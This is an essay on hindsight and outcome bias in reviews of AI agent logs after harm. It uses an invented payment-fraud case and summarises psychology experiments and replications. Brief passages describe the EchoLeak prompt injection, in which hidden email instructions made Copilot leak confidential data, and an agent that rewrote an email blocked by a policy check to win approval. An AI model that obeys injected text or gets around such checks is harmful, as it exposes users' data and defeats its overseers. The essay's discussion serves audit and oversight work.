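# Hindsight and outcome bias when complete records are reviewed after harm

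## Hindsight bias, outcome bias and the record an AI agent leaves

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to judge it as more likely or more foreseeable than it seemed beforehand. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision as worse when it happened to end badly. Psychologists measure hindsight bias by asking people how likely an outcome was, such as an election result or a football score, once some or all of them know it. They measure outcome bias by asking people to rate a decision, such as a physician's choice to operate, after telling them how it turned out. Reviewers of AI agents now have to judge both how foreseeable an outcome was and how good a decision was. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a database or a command line. When an agent does harm, a reviewer can often open its action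 log, which records its tool calls, their results and often its written reasoning.

In an invented case, a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and a clerk supervises it. One afternoon a warning appears that the bank account on an invoice differs from the one on file. The same warning has appeared on 39 earlier payments that spring, and each time the supplier had changed banks. The clerk lets the agent continue. The invoice turns out to be forged, and £40,000 goes to a thief. A week later a reviewer opens the log of that run (one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish) and finds the warning, the clerk's click on "continue" just below it, and then the payment.

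Foreseeability is how likely the fraud should have seemed that afternoon to a reasonable person with the clerk's information. Whether her decision to continue was good is a separate question. The reviewer has to judge both ex ante, from before the outcome, but can only look ex post, from after it. The two answers can differ. After 39 harmless warnings, the clerk had good reason to think fraud improbable, at perhaps one chance in forty. But a one-in-forty chance of losing £40,000 is an expected loss of £1,000, and phoning the supplier takes a few minutes, so on those figures she should have called. If the sums were similar, she should also have called on the 39 earlier occasions, when nobody would have reproached her for not calling.

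Hindsight bias distorts the answer to the question about likelihood, and outcome bias distorts the answer to the question about quality. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes two ways that knowing about a bad outcome can lower a judge's opinion of a decision. It can raise the judge's estimate of how probable the outcome was, which makes the decision look worse. It can also lower the judge's opinion directly, even when the judge knows the exact odds. To isolate the direct effect, Baron and Hershey gave their subjects everything the decision maker knew, plus the result. A reviewer with a log rarely has all that information. The clerk knew about the 39 earlier warnings, for example, but the log of a single run does not contain them. When the decision maker knew things the reviewer doesn't, the outcome can be fair evidence about what the decision maker knew.

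Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, describe hindsight effects as cognitive and outcome effects as evaluative. After a fatal operation, hindsight bias makes the death look foreseeable, while outcome bias makes the surgeon look incompetent. They tested whether the second effect works through the first. About two weeks after the 2012 Games closed, 282 people in Britain and Germany rated how well the Games had gone, how foreseeable that had been, and how good the International Olympic Committee's 2005 decision to choose London was. Those who thought the Games had gone better also rated the decision higher (a correlation of 0.46 in Britain and 0.36 in Germany). How foreseeable the outcome seemed had its own, weaker effect on ratings of the decision, and Blank and colleagues found no sign that one effect worked through the other. This was a survey about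 a success, with no experimental control over the outcome, and they expect the relation to vary from case to case. Still, it suggests that a reviewer who has carefully worked out that the fraud was a one-in-forty chance may mark the clerk down anyway because the money is gone.

### The parts of hindsight bias and where they come from

In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) reviewed a field of more than 800 papers and divided the bias into three levels.

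The lowest level is memory distortion, in which people misremember their own earlier judgement ("I said it would happen"). Researchers detect it by recording a person's forecast and asking them to recall it after the event. The reviewer in the payment case made no forecast, so has none to misremember. The clerk did make a judgement at the time, and in an interview she may sincerely recall doubts she never had.

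The next level up is inevitability, a belief about the world that, given the circumstances, the event "had to happen". The top level is a belief about oneself, that one could have foreseen the event. A reviewer who believes this thinks that anyone competent, the reviewer included, would have stopped at that warning. Researchers can look for both beliefs without an earlier forecast by comparing people who know the outcome with people who do not, as Baruch Fischhoff did in his 1975 experiments on how a war ended. Roese and Vohs treat the levels as a stack, in which believing that one could have foreseen an event includes believing that it was bound to happen. They add that the evidence for separating the levels was still sparse.

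These levels have cognitive, metacognitive and motivational sources. The cognitive sources lie in how memory works. Knowing an outcome strengthens the memories that fit it and leaves the others inactive. People also look for a causal story, and the better the story, the stronger the bias. They can accept that many causes might lead to many results when they look forward, but they tend to connect one result to one cause when they look back. An action log makes this easier because it puts events in order, and a reader who knows the last entry can easily pick out the few earlier ones that lead to it.

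The metacognitive sources of hindsight bias concern how easy a thought feels. In several experiments, people who had to give two explanations for what happened showed more hindsight bias than people who had to give ten, because the difficulty of finding ten made the event seem less obvious. When people had to explain outcomes that had not occurred, those who gave ten explanations showed more bias. The difference disappeared when the experimenters led people to blame the difficulty on something else, such as the lighting in the room. According to Roese and Vohs, asking a reviewer to explain how things could have gone differently reduces the bias, but they advise stopping at two or three alternatives. Someone who struggles to think of a tenth may conclude that the actual outcome was the only one possible.

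The motivational sources of hindsight bias are the wish for an orderly world and the wish to think well of oneself. Because of the second, people who had control over a failure tend to claim that nobody could have seen it coming, whereas bystanders tend to claim that they knew all along. The clerk and the reviewer therefore have reason to err in opposite directions, and a compromise between their accounts may still be wrong.

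Roese and Vohs also describe an experiment in which participants followed a short sequence of events and repeatedly estimated how likely a given ending was. After learning the ending, they tried to reproduce their estimates. They remembered well how their confidence had risen, including how steeply, but they placed the whole rise too early. If reviewers who read a log from top to bottom do the same, they will correctly see that the signs of trouble accumulated but will think the signs became sufficient earlier than they did.

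### What a reviewer may learn from the harm

A reviewer can still learn from what happened. According to Roese and Vohs, knowledge gained from an outcome is useful when it guides present action and future plans, but it leads to error when people use it to judge someone who did not have it.

In the payment case, the two uses call for different estimates of the risk. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a short record, adds one to the number of bad cases and two to the number of all cases, then divides the first by the second. The estimate is 1/41, or about one in forty, before the forged invoice and 2/42, or one in twenty-one, after it. The reviewer should use the earlier figure to judge the clerk and the later one to rewrite the company's rules on changed bank accounts.

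The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that learning that an event happened can rationally raise one's estimate of how strongly the earlier evidence pointed to it, though Hedden grants that people may raise it too much. *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024) replies that psychologists often design their studies with this point in mind and still find ample evidence of both biases.

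### What an action log contains and what it lacks

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) describe what an investigator needs after an agent causes harm. According to them, a full log records every input and output: the developer's standing instructions, the user's requests, outside material such as web pages, the model's reasoning trace, its actions, and details such as timestamps and version numbers. It also covers the scaffolding, which is the code around the model that assembles its instructions and connects it to tools.

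Investigators use this material to test three kinds of explanation. System factors concern how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors concern the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, a label Ezell and colleagues use without assuming a human-like mind. The forged invoice would be a contextual factor, and the lack of an automatic block on unfamiliar accounts would be a system factor. The agent's failure to give weight to the mismatch would be a cognitive error.

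Investigators cannot settle all of this from logs alone. They also need documentation of the system and its recent changes, information about the tools, and the exact model version and settings if they want to rerun the incident. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. They could not tell from public information whether the model had failed to recognise the hidden commands or had recognised them and complied.

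Real logs are often incomplete. In 2025 Anthropic deleted inputs and outputs after 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. An agent's reasoning trace does not always match the process that produced its action. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that many logs record a database call without the query or the data that came back, and that retries and approvals are often missing. In the paper's example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewrites the message and gets a person's approval. An auditor who finds only the final email cannot tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or got around a rule.

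A log's reliability also depends on who writes it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that agents often record their own approvals and that a log cannot show an event that nobody recorded. A common safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the previous one so that later edits can be detected. Zhao cites a test in which a hash chain over an agent system's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that system caught all 28. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) adds that even an unaltered log may lack the fact a finding depends on.

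The log records the clerk's click, but not whether she opened the invoice, how long she looked, what else was on her screen, or what she had come to expect after 39 false alarms. That expectation reflects a base rate, the frequency of an event among all cases of its kind, including those that ended well. A reviewer has to look for it in other runs. In a teaching case, Zhao follows an agent's email whose log includes a confirmation under a user's account. A reader can conclude only that the interface recorded a confirmation. Even a complete set of records would not show what the person understood or intended.

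Standards do little to close this gap. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites a requirement from OWASP, a software security organisation, that logs of security-critical actions include the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the decision. It does not cover what the approver saw. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, but it does not specify a log for an agent's session. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also record the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. That would give a reviewer much more information about the agent's side of the decision, but no more about the supervisor's.

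The supervisor's side matters because supervising an agent is hard. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a supervisor must follow the agent's reasoning, its choice of tools, the data it passes to them, its plans and its output while it works. Supervisors tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and more readily if they see it before forming their own view. Less is known about how they cope in practice, because research has only begun to study oversight in real settings (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI agents, suggests that a review after an incident should ask whether human oversight was working and how the interface shaped the user's understanding of the agent. A reviewer cannot answer either question from the agent's log alone.

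### Who may be blamed

Nian and colleagues describe responsibility as a chain that runs from the user through the agent to the tools and services it calls, sometimes with a human approval in between. In the payment case a reviewer could blame any of four parties:

- the agent, which sent the money despite the mismatch;
- the clerk who supervised it and let it continue;
- the people who set its permissions and allowed it to pay an unfamiliar account without a second signature;
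- the developer, who trained the model or built the software around it.

A finding against the agent usually leads to a finding against one of the others, because somebody has to retrain it, restrict it or stop using it. The choice may depend on who is easiest to see. Roese and Vohs report that people tend to settle on the first explanation that comes to mind, which is usually something a person did, and that observers hold the most visually prominent person in a scene more responsible. In the log of the payment run, the clerk's click is the only human act after the warning. The manager gave the agent authority over unfamiliar accounts months earlier, on a settings page, and the log doesn't record that decision.

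## Fischhoff's 1975 experiments on how a war ended

We can't tell whether knowing about the theft changed the reviewer's verdict in the payment case, because no second reviewer has read the same log without knowing how it ended. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003) compared the judgments of people who knew an outcome with those of people who didn't. In *Judgment and Decision Making*, he recalls that historian Roberta Wohlstetter's book on the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced him. Wohlstetter showed how people blamed the naval commander, Kimmel, for missing signals that had been buried in noise before the attack.

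### The passage and its four endings

The best-known passage, about 150 words long, comes from the history book *The Age of Reform*. It describes how Hastings, the British governor-general of India, decided in 1814 to stop raids by the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some of the facts favor the British and others the Gurkhas. The Gurkhas had only some 12,000 men, but they were brave and the ground suited their tactics. The older British commanders knew only war on the plains, the troops and their animals suffered from heat and cold, and the officers learned caution only after "sharp reverses". The passage stops before the war ends.

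Fischhoff listed four possible endings and divided 100 students in Jerusalem at random into five groups. One group read the passage alone. Each of the other four also read a sentence presenting a different ending as what had happened. The British won, so three of these groups read a false ending. Everyone then estimated how probable each ending was in light of the information in the passage. The four estimates had to add up to 100%.

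| Ending | Average probability from readers who knew no ending | Average probability from readers who believed this ending had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Readers who were told that the war had ended in a particular way rated that ending roughly 15 to 23 percentage points more likely than readers who were not told an outcome. Those told that the Gurkhas had won, which never happened, rated a Gurkha victory nearly twice as likely.

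Fischhoff ran the same test with three other passages, one on a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two on patients in psychotherapy. He also repeated the war and near-riot passages with more groups of students, which made 24 comparisons in total. In all 24, readers gave a higher probability to the ending they believed had happened. The average increase was 10.8 points, and 22 of the 24 differences were statistically significant on their own. Only 2.1% of readers gave their ending a probability of 100%.

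Learning an ending roughly doubled the odds people gave it (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). The less likely an ending had seemed to readers who weren't told how the war ended, the more its odds grew. If the odds also doubled for the reviewer of the payment case, a one-in-forty chance of fraud would look like about one in twenty, which would be a modest error. But the least likely ending in the experiments had a probability of about 6%, so they provide little evidence of how far people exaggerate rarer harms.

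### Asking readers to ignore the ending

These results alone do not prove that the participants made a mistake. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four wars just like this one, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the Gurkhas win a fifth, the judge can justifiably put their chances above 50%. Hedden's argument that people can learn from an outcome how strong the evidence was would apply to this judge. But the judge should still be able to report that the earlier estimate was 50%.

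Fischhoff tested whether people could ignore an ending they had been told. He gave 80 students all four passages, each with an ending, and told them to answer as they would have done "had you not known what happened". In 13 of 16 cases they still gave the reported ending a higher probability than readers who had seen no ending. The average difference was 9.2 percentage points, compared with 10.8 when readers were not asked to ignore the ending. For one therapy patient, readers who had seen no ending gave the true outcome a probability of 34.4%, and readers who were trying to ignore it gave it 52.8%.

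The Gurkha war produced the weakest result in this experiment. Students who were trying to ignore a British victory gave it a probability of 29.8%, almost the same as the 29.4% from readers who were not told an ending. Only the probability of a stalemate with a peace settlement rose clearly, from 12.4% to 21.2%. Fischhoff could explain this only as sampling error, which is plausible with fewer than 20 readers in most groups. He also took the comparison figures from his earlier groups instead of assigning students at random to know or not know the ending. The evidence that readers failed to ignore the ending therefore comes from the other three passages, where the probability rose in 11 of 12 comparisons.

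In a last experiment, 94 students guessed how students at other universities, who did not know the outcome, had rated the likelihood of each ending. Those who had read an ending guessed higher ratings for it than those who had not, in 14 of 16 cases and by 8.7 points on average. This time the effect also appeared for the war. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won guessed that the others had given that ending 42.6%, while students who had read no ending guessed 24.5%.

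The guesses about other people closely resembled the answers that students gave for themselves. Fischhoff concluded that people who are asked how others would judge report how they think they themselves would have judged. This is a problem for any review that depends on foreseeability, because a reviewer who knows about the theft is likely to credit a reasonable person with the doubts that the reviewer now believes he or she would have had.

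With Ruth Beyth, Fischhoff also tested how people remembered their own forecasts. Shortly before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

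Fischhoff's explanation is that people merge an ending with everything else they know as soon as they hear it. This takes so little effort that they do not notice their view has changed, and they cannot return to their earlier view. He also suggests that someone who knows the ending may reason backwards from it, much as a person who solves a maze from the exit does not see the wrong turnings that face someone at the entrance.

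### How the ending changed which facts seemed relevant

Fischhoff also split the war passage into twelve facts and asked readers to rate, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each had been to the outcome. One fact was that the officers learned caution after sharp reverses. Readers who believed that the British had won rated it 5.78, compared with 4.28 among readers who knew no ending and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. A setback that taught the officers something looks important if they went on to win. Readers who believed that the British had won rated the small size of the Gurkha force less relevant than readers who knew no ending did (4.44 compared with 6.00), although one might expect a small enemy to help explain a British victory.

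The endings changed which facts readers considered relevant, but none made the facts as a whole seem more relevant. The ending still affected readers' ratings when Fischhoff told them to ignore it. Those trying to ignore a British victory thought they would have seen that the officers' caution mattered even without knowing the outcome.

Knowing the outcome also changes which facts seem relevant, and for the reviewer of an action log this may matter more than the change in probabilities. Fischhoff quotes Wohlstetter on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." The log of the payment run contains many entries, and the reviewer has to decide which of them deserved attention that afternoon. After the theft, the mismatch between bank accounts is clearly the important one, but the clerk saw it as the fortieth warning of a kind that had never indicated a problem.

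In the guessing experiment, readers who knew an ending also gave more reasons for their answers. In the original experiment, they relied less on the passage and more on outside knowledge. Knowing the result may show people where to look for reasons. A long, well-argued list of warning signs in a review is therefore weak evidence that anybody could have recognized those signs in time.

Fischhoff thought the bias damaged learning as well as fairness. People who find the past unsurprising see little reason to change how they predict the future. A decision maker who believes the disaster was foreseeable can do little except regret not acting, and a critic who believes it will see incompetence. Either way, the system that let one mistake become a disaster may not change. In the payment case, the company would reprimand the clerk and still have no automatic block on unfamiliar accounts.

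The psychologist J. M. Flach disagreed in part, in a commentary printed with the Fischhoff reprint. Flach quotes a surgeon who cut a patient's bile duct after mistaking it for another and lost sleep over it for several nights. Flach writes that the surgeon may have blamed himself too severely but will probably be safer afterwards, because exaggerated regret makes people cautious. This is a reasonable defence of hindsight in people who will face the same choice again, but it does little to justify hindsight in a reviewer judging somebody else. A more cautious company might also add more warnings, and the clerk already had too many to take seriously.

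### How well the effect has held up

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) pooled 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it likely. This corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. They called the effect small. Its size depended on how familiar people were with the task and on what they learned about the outcome. They estimated that the bias might change no one's decisions under some of these conditions, and the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people under others.

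In *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) found an average *d* of 0.39 across 95 studies, which is almost the same size. With an effect of that size, about 65% of people who do not know an outcome give it a lower probability than the average person who does.

Both averages probably overstate the effect for accident reviews, which examine real events with bad outcomes, such as an agent losing a company's money. Much of the research uses almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, and these produce larger effects than real events or case histories. Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones.

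The 1975 experiments have a mixed replication record. Chen, Feldman and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, closely repeated the experiment in which readers tried to ignore the ending, using 890 participants and a plan registered in advance. They found the bias, with a mean *d* of 0.60, which is larger than the average in either meta-analysis. They also repeated a 1977 study by Slovic and Fischhoff about the results of scientific experiments. That replication succeeded, with 608 participants and a mean *d* of 0.40, according to *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in the replication atlas run by the open-science group FORRT.

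Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) repeated the 1975 experiment in a preregistered study of 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference between readers who were told an ending and readers who were not. The pooled effect across all their comparisons was *d* = 0.12, and they concluded that the original replicates poorly. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* also lists a failed replication by Pinto from 2024. The two studies may not be independent, because both added questions about depression and report their main result in almost the same words.

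The average of the 0.60 and the 0.12, weighted by the number of participants, is roughly 0.44, close to the figure from 2004. The Brazilian study does not show that the bias is absent, given some 250 other effects in the older literature. But the same passages and instructions gave a substantial effect in one large sample and almost none in another, so a reviewer cannot correct for hindsight by subtracting a fixed number of points from an estimate.

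The parts of hindsight bias can move in opposite directions. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated how foreseeable and how inevitable an outcome was, both before and after they learned it. Both ratings fell afterwards, but participants' memory of what they had expected shifted towards what happened. A person can therefore sincerely believe that nobody could have predicted an outcome and still misremember their own forecast as closer to it.

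Experimenters have found hindsight bias among mock jurors and people looking at X-rays, so it does not depend on written stories about distant wars.

### What reduces the bias and what does not

In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff reviewed the research and found that warning people about hindsight bias had no discernible effect. Pohl and Hell reported the same in *No Reduction in Hindsight Bias after Complete Information and Repeated Testing* (1996). In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 people remembered their confidence before a task as closer to how well they had then done than it really was (*d* = 0.36), and more general training in judging their own thinking made no significant difference to this. A reminder at the top of a review form to beware of hindsight is therefore probably useless.

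Experience may not help much either. Roese and Vohs note that the 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to a smaller bias, but that the 2004 one, which included more studies and defined experts more strictly, found no relation.

The most promising way to reduce hindsight bias is to explain how things could have turned out differently, as Roese and Vohs recommend. Arkes and colleagues tried this in 1988 with medical specialists, who read a patient's symptoms and considered competing diagnoses, such as alcohol withdrawal, brain injury and Alzheimer's disease. The specialists then learned which diagnosis was correct. Some had to write down a reason why each diagnosis might be true, which reduced their hindsight bias but did not remove it. Roese and Vohs cite similar results in accounting, law and political analysis, and they call the method consistently effective.

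The meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues is less encouraging, because studies in which researchers tried to reduce the bias did not find smaller effects than other studies. That average covers many kinds of attempt, so a method that works may be hidden among warnings that don't. The result is still a reason not to expect much from any single technique.

*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes the possibility that people who consider an alternative split the difference between the two outcomes. That would help with the Gurkha war, where the true chances were somewhere in the middle, but much less with a rare harm. A reviewer who starts out sure that the fraud was bound to happen, and then moves halfway towards thinking it could not have happened, ends up at about 50%, when the clerk's figure was one in forty. For rare harms, the reviewer also needs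 the base rate.

The wording of the question also matters. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports Hirt and Markman's finding that considering any other outcome helped about as much as considering the opposite one, but adds that evidence from clinical reasoning is limited. Roese and Vohs point out that thinking only that the outcome could have been different tends to reduce hindsight bias, while thinking of one prominent cause that would have changed it tends to increase the bias, because the cause supplies a satisfying explanation. "The invoice might well have been genuine" is therefore a safer thought for the reviewer than "if only she had phoned the supplier", which is the kind of thought many incident reviews ask for.

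Another remedy is to record reasons before the outcome is known. Hell, Gigerenzer and colleagues (1988) asked people numerical questions, told them the correct answers and then asked them to recall their original answers. Recall was less biased when people had given a reason with their original answer. In the payment case, the clerk could have typed a few words when she let the agent continue, such as "39 earlier changes, all genuine". Her note would have helped her remember what she thought and put that base rate in the log for the reviewer.

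## Doctors judged by how the patient fared

A note like that would give the reviewer the clerk's odds, but it might not protect her from outcome bias. Fischhoff's experiments didn't test for that bias, because his readers estimated probabilities and never judged a decision. In 1988 Baron and Hershey told people the odds and asked them how good the decision was.

### One operation with two endings

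In the first of five experiments, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read about a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. The students rated the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite inexcusable) through 0 (both choices equally good) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions included a reminder to rate the quality of the thinking behind the decision.

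The decision to operate scored 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Baron and Hershey had chosen the 8% risk of death to make the choice look difficult, but operating was easy to defend. If the life expectancy of 70 applies to patients who survive the operation, having it gives the man an average lifespan of about 69 years (92% of 70 plus 8% of 55) instead of 65, with less pain.

Each student rated both versions, with other cases in between, so they could notice that only the ending differed. Many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Across seven such pairs of medical cases, students gave both versions the same rating 46% of the time, rated the success higher 44% of the time and the failure higher 9% of the time. Ratings dropped most in a case where a physician chose between two diagnostic tests that were equally good overall. Students rated the choice of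 test close to 0 when the later treatment worked and about −1.3 when it didn't.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. One was unsure, and seven said no, though those seven had rated successes higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four had favoured the successes, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points. The groups are tiny, but the results match Fischhoff's finding that people who try to ignore an outcome mostly fail.

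A student might reasonably have taken a patient's death as a sign that the surgeon was clumsy. In a later experiment, Baron and Hershey therefore told 29 people that the physician who made the decision did not perform the operation and knew nothing they didn't, and asked these participants to predict the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. Physicians whose patients did well scored 3.4 points higher, even after Baron and Hershey excluded everyone who thought outcomes should count. The difference was small, but nothing justified it. One person who thought outcomes should count explained that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

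Gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel removed any remaining doubt about hidden information. A man could choose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from 30 to −30, people rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the $200, they rated the decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. The clerk in the payment case could have been judged the same way for being more careful. If she had phoned the supplier about each of the 39 earlier warnings, every call would have confirmed a genuine change of bank, and her manager might have thought her fussy.

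Outcomes affect these ratings partly because they draw attention to the arguments that fit them. After a successful operation, people gave more weight to the reasons for operating, and after a death they gave more weight to the risk, much as Fischhoff's readers changed their minds about which facts mattered. But this shift appeared only for physicians' decisions to operate and for the gambles that people took. It did not appear when the patient made the decision, yet the outcome still affected those ratings, so the shift cannot be the whole explanation.

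In the last experiment, the outcome made people prefer the worse decision maker. Baron gave 111 students in a class on decision-making an imaginary partner who chose between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card won each of them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the proportion in the other. The partner drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested the unknown deck held few red cards, but less sense after a red card. Yet when the partner won both draws, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the partner choose again and one became less willing. When the partner lost both, 3 of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

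### The 2023 replication

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. Each person read only one version and had to answer questions about its facts before rating the decision. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure (*d* = 1.10). When the patient made the decision, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90 (*d* = 0.77). These effects are about two to three times as large as the average hindsight effect in the 2004 meta-analysis, but they come from a single story.

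Ratings also varied more after a failure, with some people still approving of the operation and others condemning it. The average stayed above zero, so people on the whole withheld praise from the physician without calling the decision wrong. Because everyone learned an outcome, the experiment cannot show how much of the gap came from success raising the ratings and how much from failure lowering them.

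Unlike the 1988 students, participants in 2023 thought outcomes should count, with an average above 4 in every group on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). The study design may explain some of the difference. The 1988 students had just rated the same decisions with both endings, whereas the 2023 participants had seen one ending and answered right after judging the decision. A reviewer of a real incident also sees only one ending. Only 44 people in 2023 said that outcomes should not count, and they showed the bias too, with average ratings of 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure.

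Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether most people in that situation would choose the operation. The answers averaged 4.04 out of 5 after success and 3.78 after failure, and an exploratory analysis suggested that this difference accounts for about 15% of the bias. The shift is small, but it affects the standard a reviewer applies. Someone who asks what a reasonable clerk would have done with the warning may reach a different answer because they know about the theft.

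In related work, Gino, Shu and Bazerman reported in 2010 that chance outcomes affected how ethical people thought a decision was, but *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not confirm the result in its main test.

### Anaesthetists reviewing other anaesthetists

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, recruited 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases where a patient had come to harm under anaesthesia. The cases covered eight kinds of complication. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that changed only the severity of the injury, from temporary to permanent or from permanent to temporary.

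The reviewers did not know the purpose of the study. They rated the care in each case as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, using their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. Severity made a significant difference to the ratings in 15 of the 21 pairs of cases.

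These reviewers were experts in the field they were judging and, like incident reviewers, worked from written case summaries. Every patient in the study had suffered some injury, so the gap reflects only how bad the injury was. But unlike Baron and Hershey's students, the anaesthetists were not assured that they had all the relevant information. A summary might include a fall in the patient's oxygen level but not how long it lasted, and a permanent injury could suggest that it lasted longer. The researchers had changed only the injury, so that inference would have been wrong, but a reviewer who didn't know this could reasonably have made it.

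### When a bad outcome is evidence

Baron and Hershey had already made this argument in 1988. They wrote that a judge who knows only that a decision ended badly can reasonably suspect at first that somebody decided badly. The outcome is especially useful when the decision maker has a motive to mislead. In *Judgment by outcomes* (1992), Hershey and Baron again considered when such judgments are justified, and criticised research on the subject for failing to establish that they are a bias.

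Harm can be strong evidence of carelessness, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 20% of decisions are careless, and that harm follows 5% of careless decisions and 1% of careful ones. Out of 1,000 decisions, the 200 careless ones lead to 10 harms and the 800 careful ones lead to 8. Careless decisions therefore account for 10 of the 18 harms, or 56%. A reviewer who knows only that harm occurred should raise the estimated chance of carelessness from 20% to 56%.

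Bayes' rule gives the same result. It multiplies the old odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the evidence turns up under one explanation as under the other. The old odds of carelessness are 1 to 4, and harm is five times as common after a careless decision, so the new odds are 5 to 4.

Harmless outcomes are much weaker evidence. Of the 982 decisions that end well, 190 (19.3%) are careless. One good result should therefore hardly change anyone's opinion of an operator, and the credit that Baron and Hershey's students gave to successful physicians would have been undeserved even if the students had known nothing about the odds. Reviewing only harmful decisions is also a poor way to find careless people. In the example, a company that did so would miss 190 of the 200 careless decisions.

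Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, objected that Hershey and Baron's criticism rested on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. The plain version of that fallacy is to reason that careless people cause harm, this person caused harm, and so this person is careless. The calculation avoids the fallacy as long as the reviewer includes the base rate. If only 2% of operators were careless, a harm would raise the chance of carelessness to just 9%, because the careful majority would cause nearly all the harms. A reviewer who jumps from "carelessness makes harm five times as likely" to "this operator was probably careless" commits the fallacy. Even at 56%, nearly half the operators a reviewer would suspect were careful.

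Courts face the same problem when they decide whether a jury should hear about the outcome. The essay *Hindsight Evidence* proposes that an outcome counts as evidence to the extent that one side's version of the facts was more likely to produce it than the other side's, which is the likelihood ratio in legal terms. Under a US rule of evidence, the judge must then weigh the outcome's value as evidence against the risk that it will prejudice the jury.

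The same method can test whether reasonable inference could explain the anaesthetists' ratings. If the share of "appropriate" ratings is taken as the probability that care was appropriate, a fall of 31 percentage points is justified only if the odds of poor care are at least 3.6 times as high after a permanent injury as after a temporary one. (The factor is 3.6 when the share falls from 65.5% to 34.5%, and larger for any other 31-point fall.) That might be true of some complications, but it is hard to believe as an average over a mixed set of 21, where a patient's age and general health presumably also affected who recovered.

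### What a fuller record changes

The outcome is useful to a reviewer only as evidence of how careful the operator was, so it adds nothing if the record already settles that question. If the log proves that an operator made every check a careful person would make, the chance that the operator was careless is zero, and learning of the harm doesn't raise it. The harm must then be one of the 8 that careful operators cause in every 1,000 decisions.

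Most records provide some evidence but not proof. For example, careful operators might leave a trace of a particular check, such as opening the supplier's file, in 90% of cases and careless operators in 10%, while the trace itself has no effect on whether harm follows.

| What the record contains | Chance that the operator was careless, before the harm is known | The same chance, after the harm is known |
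|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the check | 20% | 56% |
| A trace of the check | 3% | 12% |
| No trace, though the system would have logged one | 69% | 92% |
| Proof that the operator was careful | 0% | 0% |

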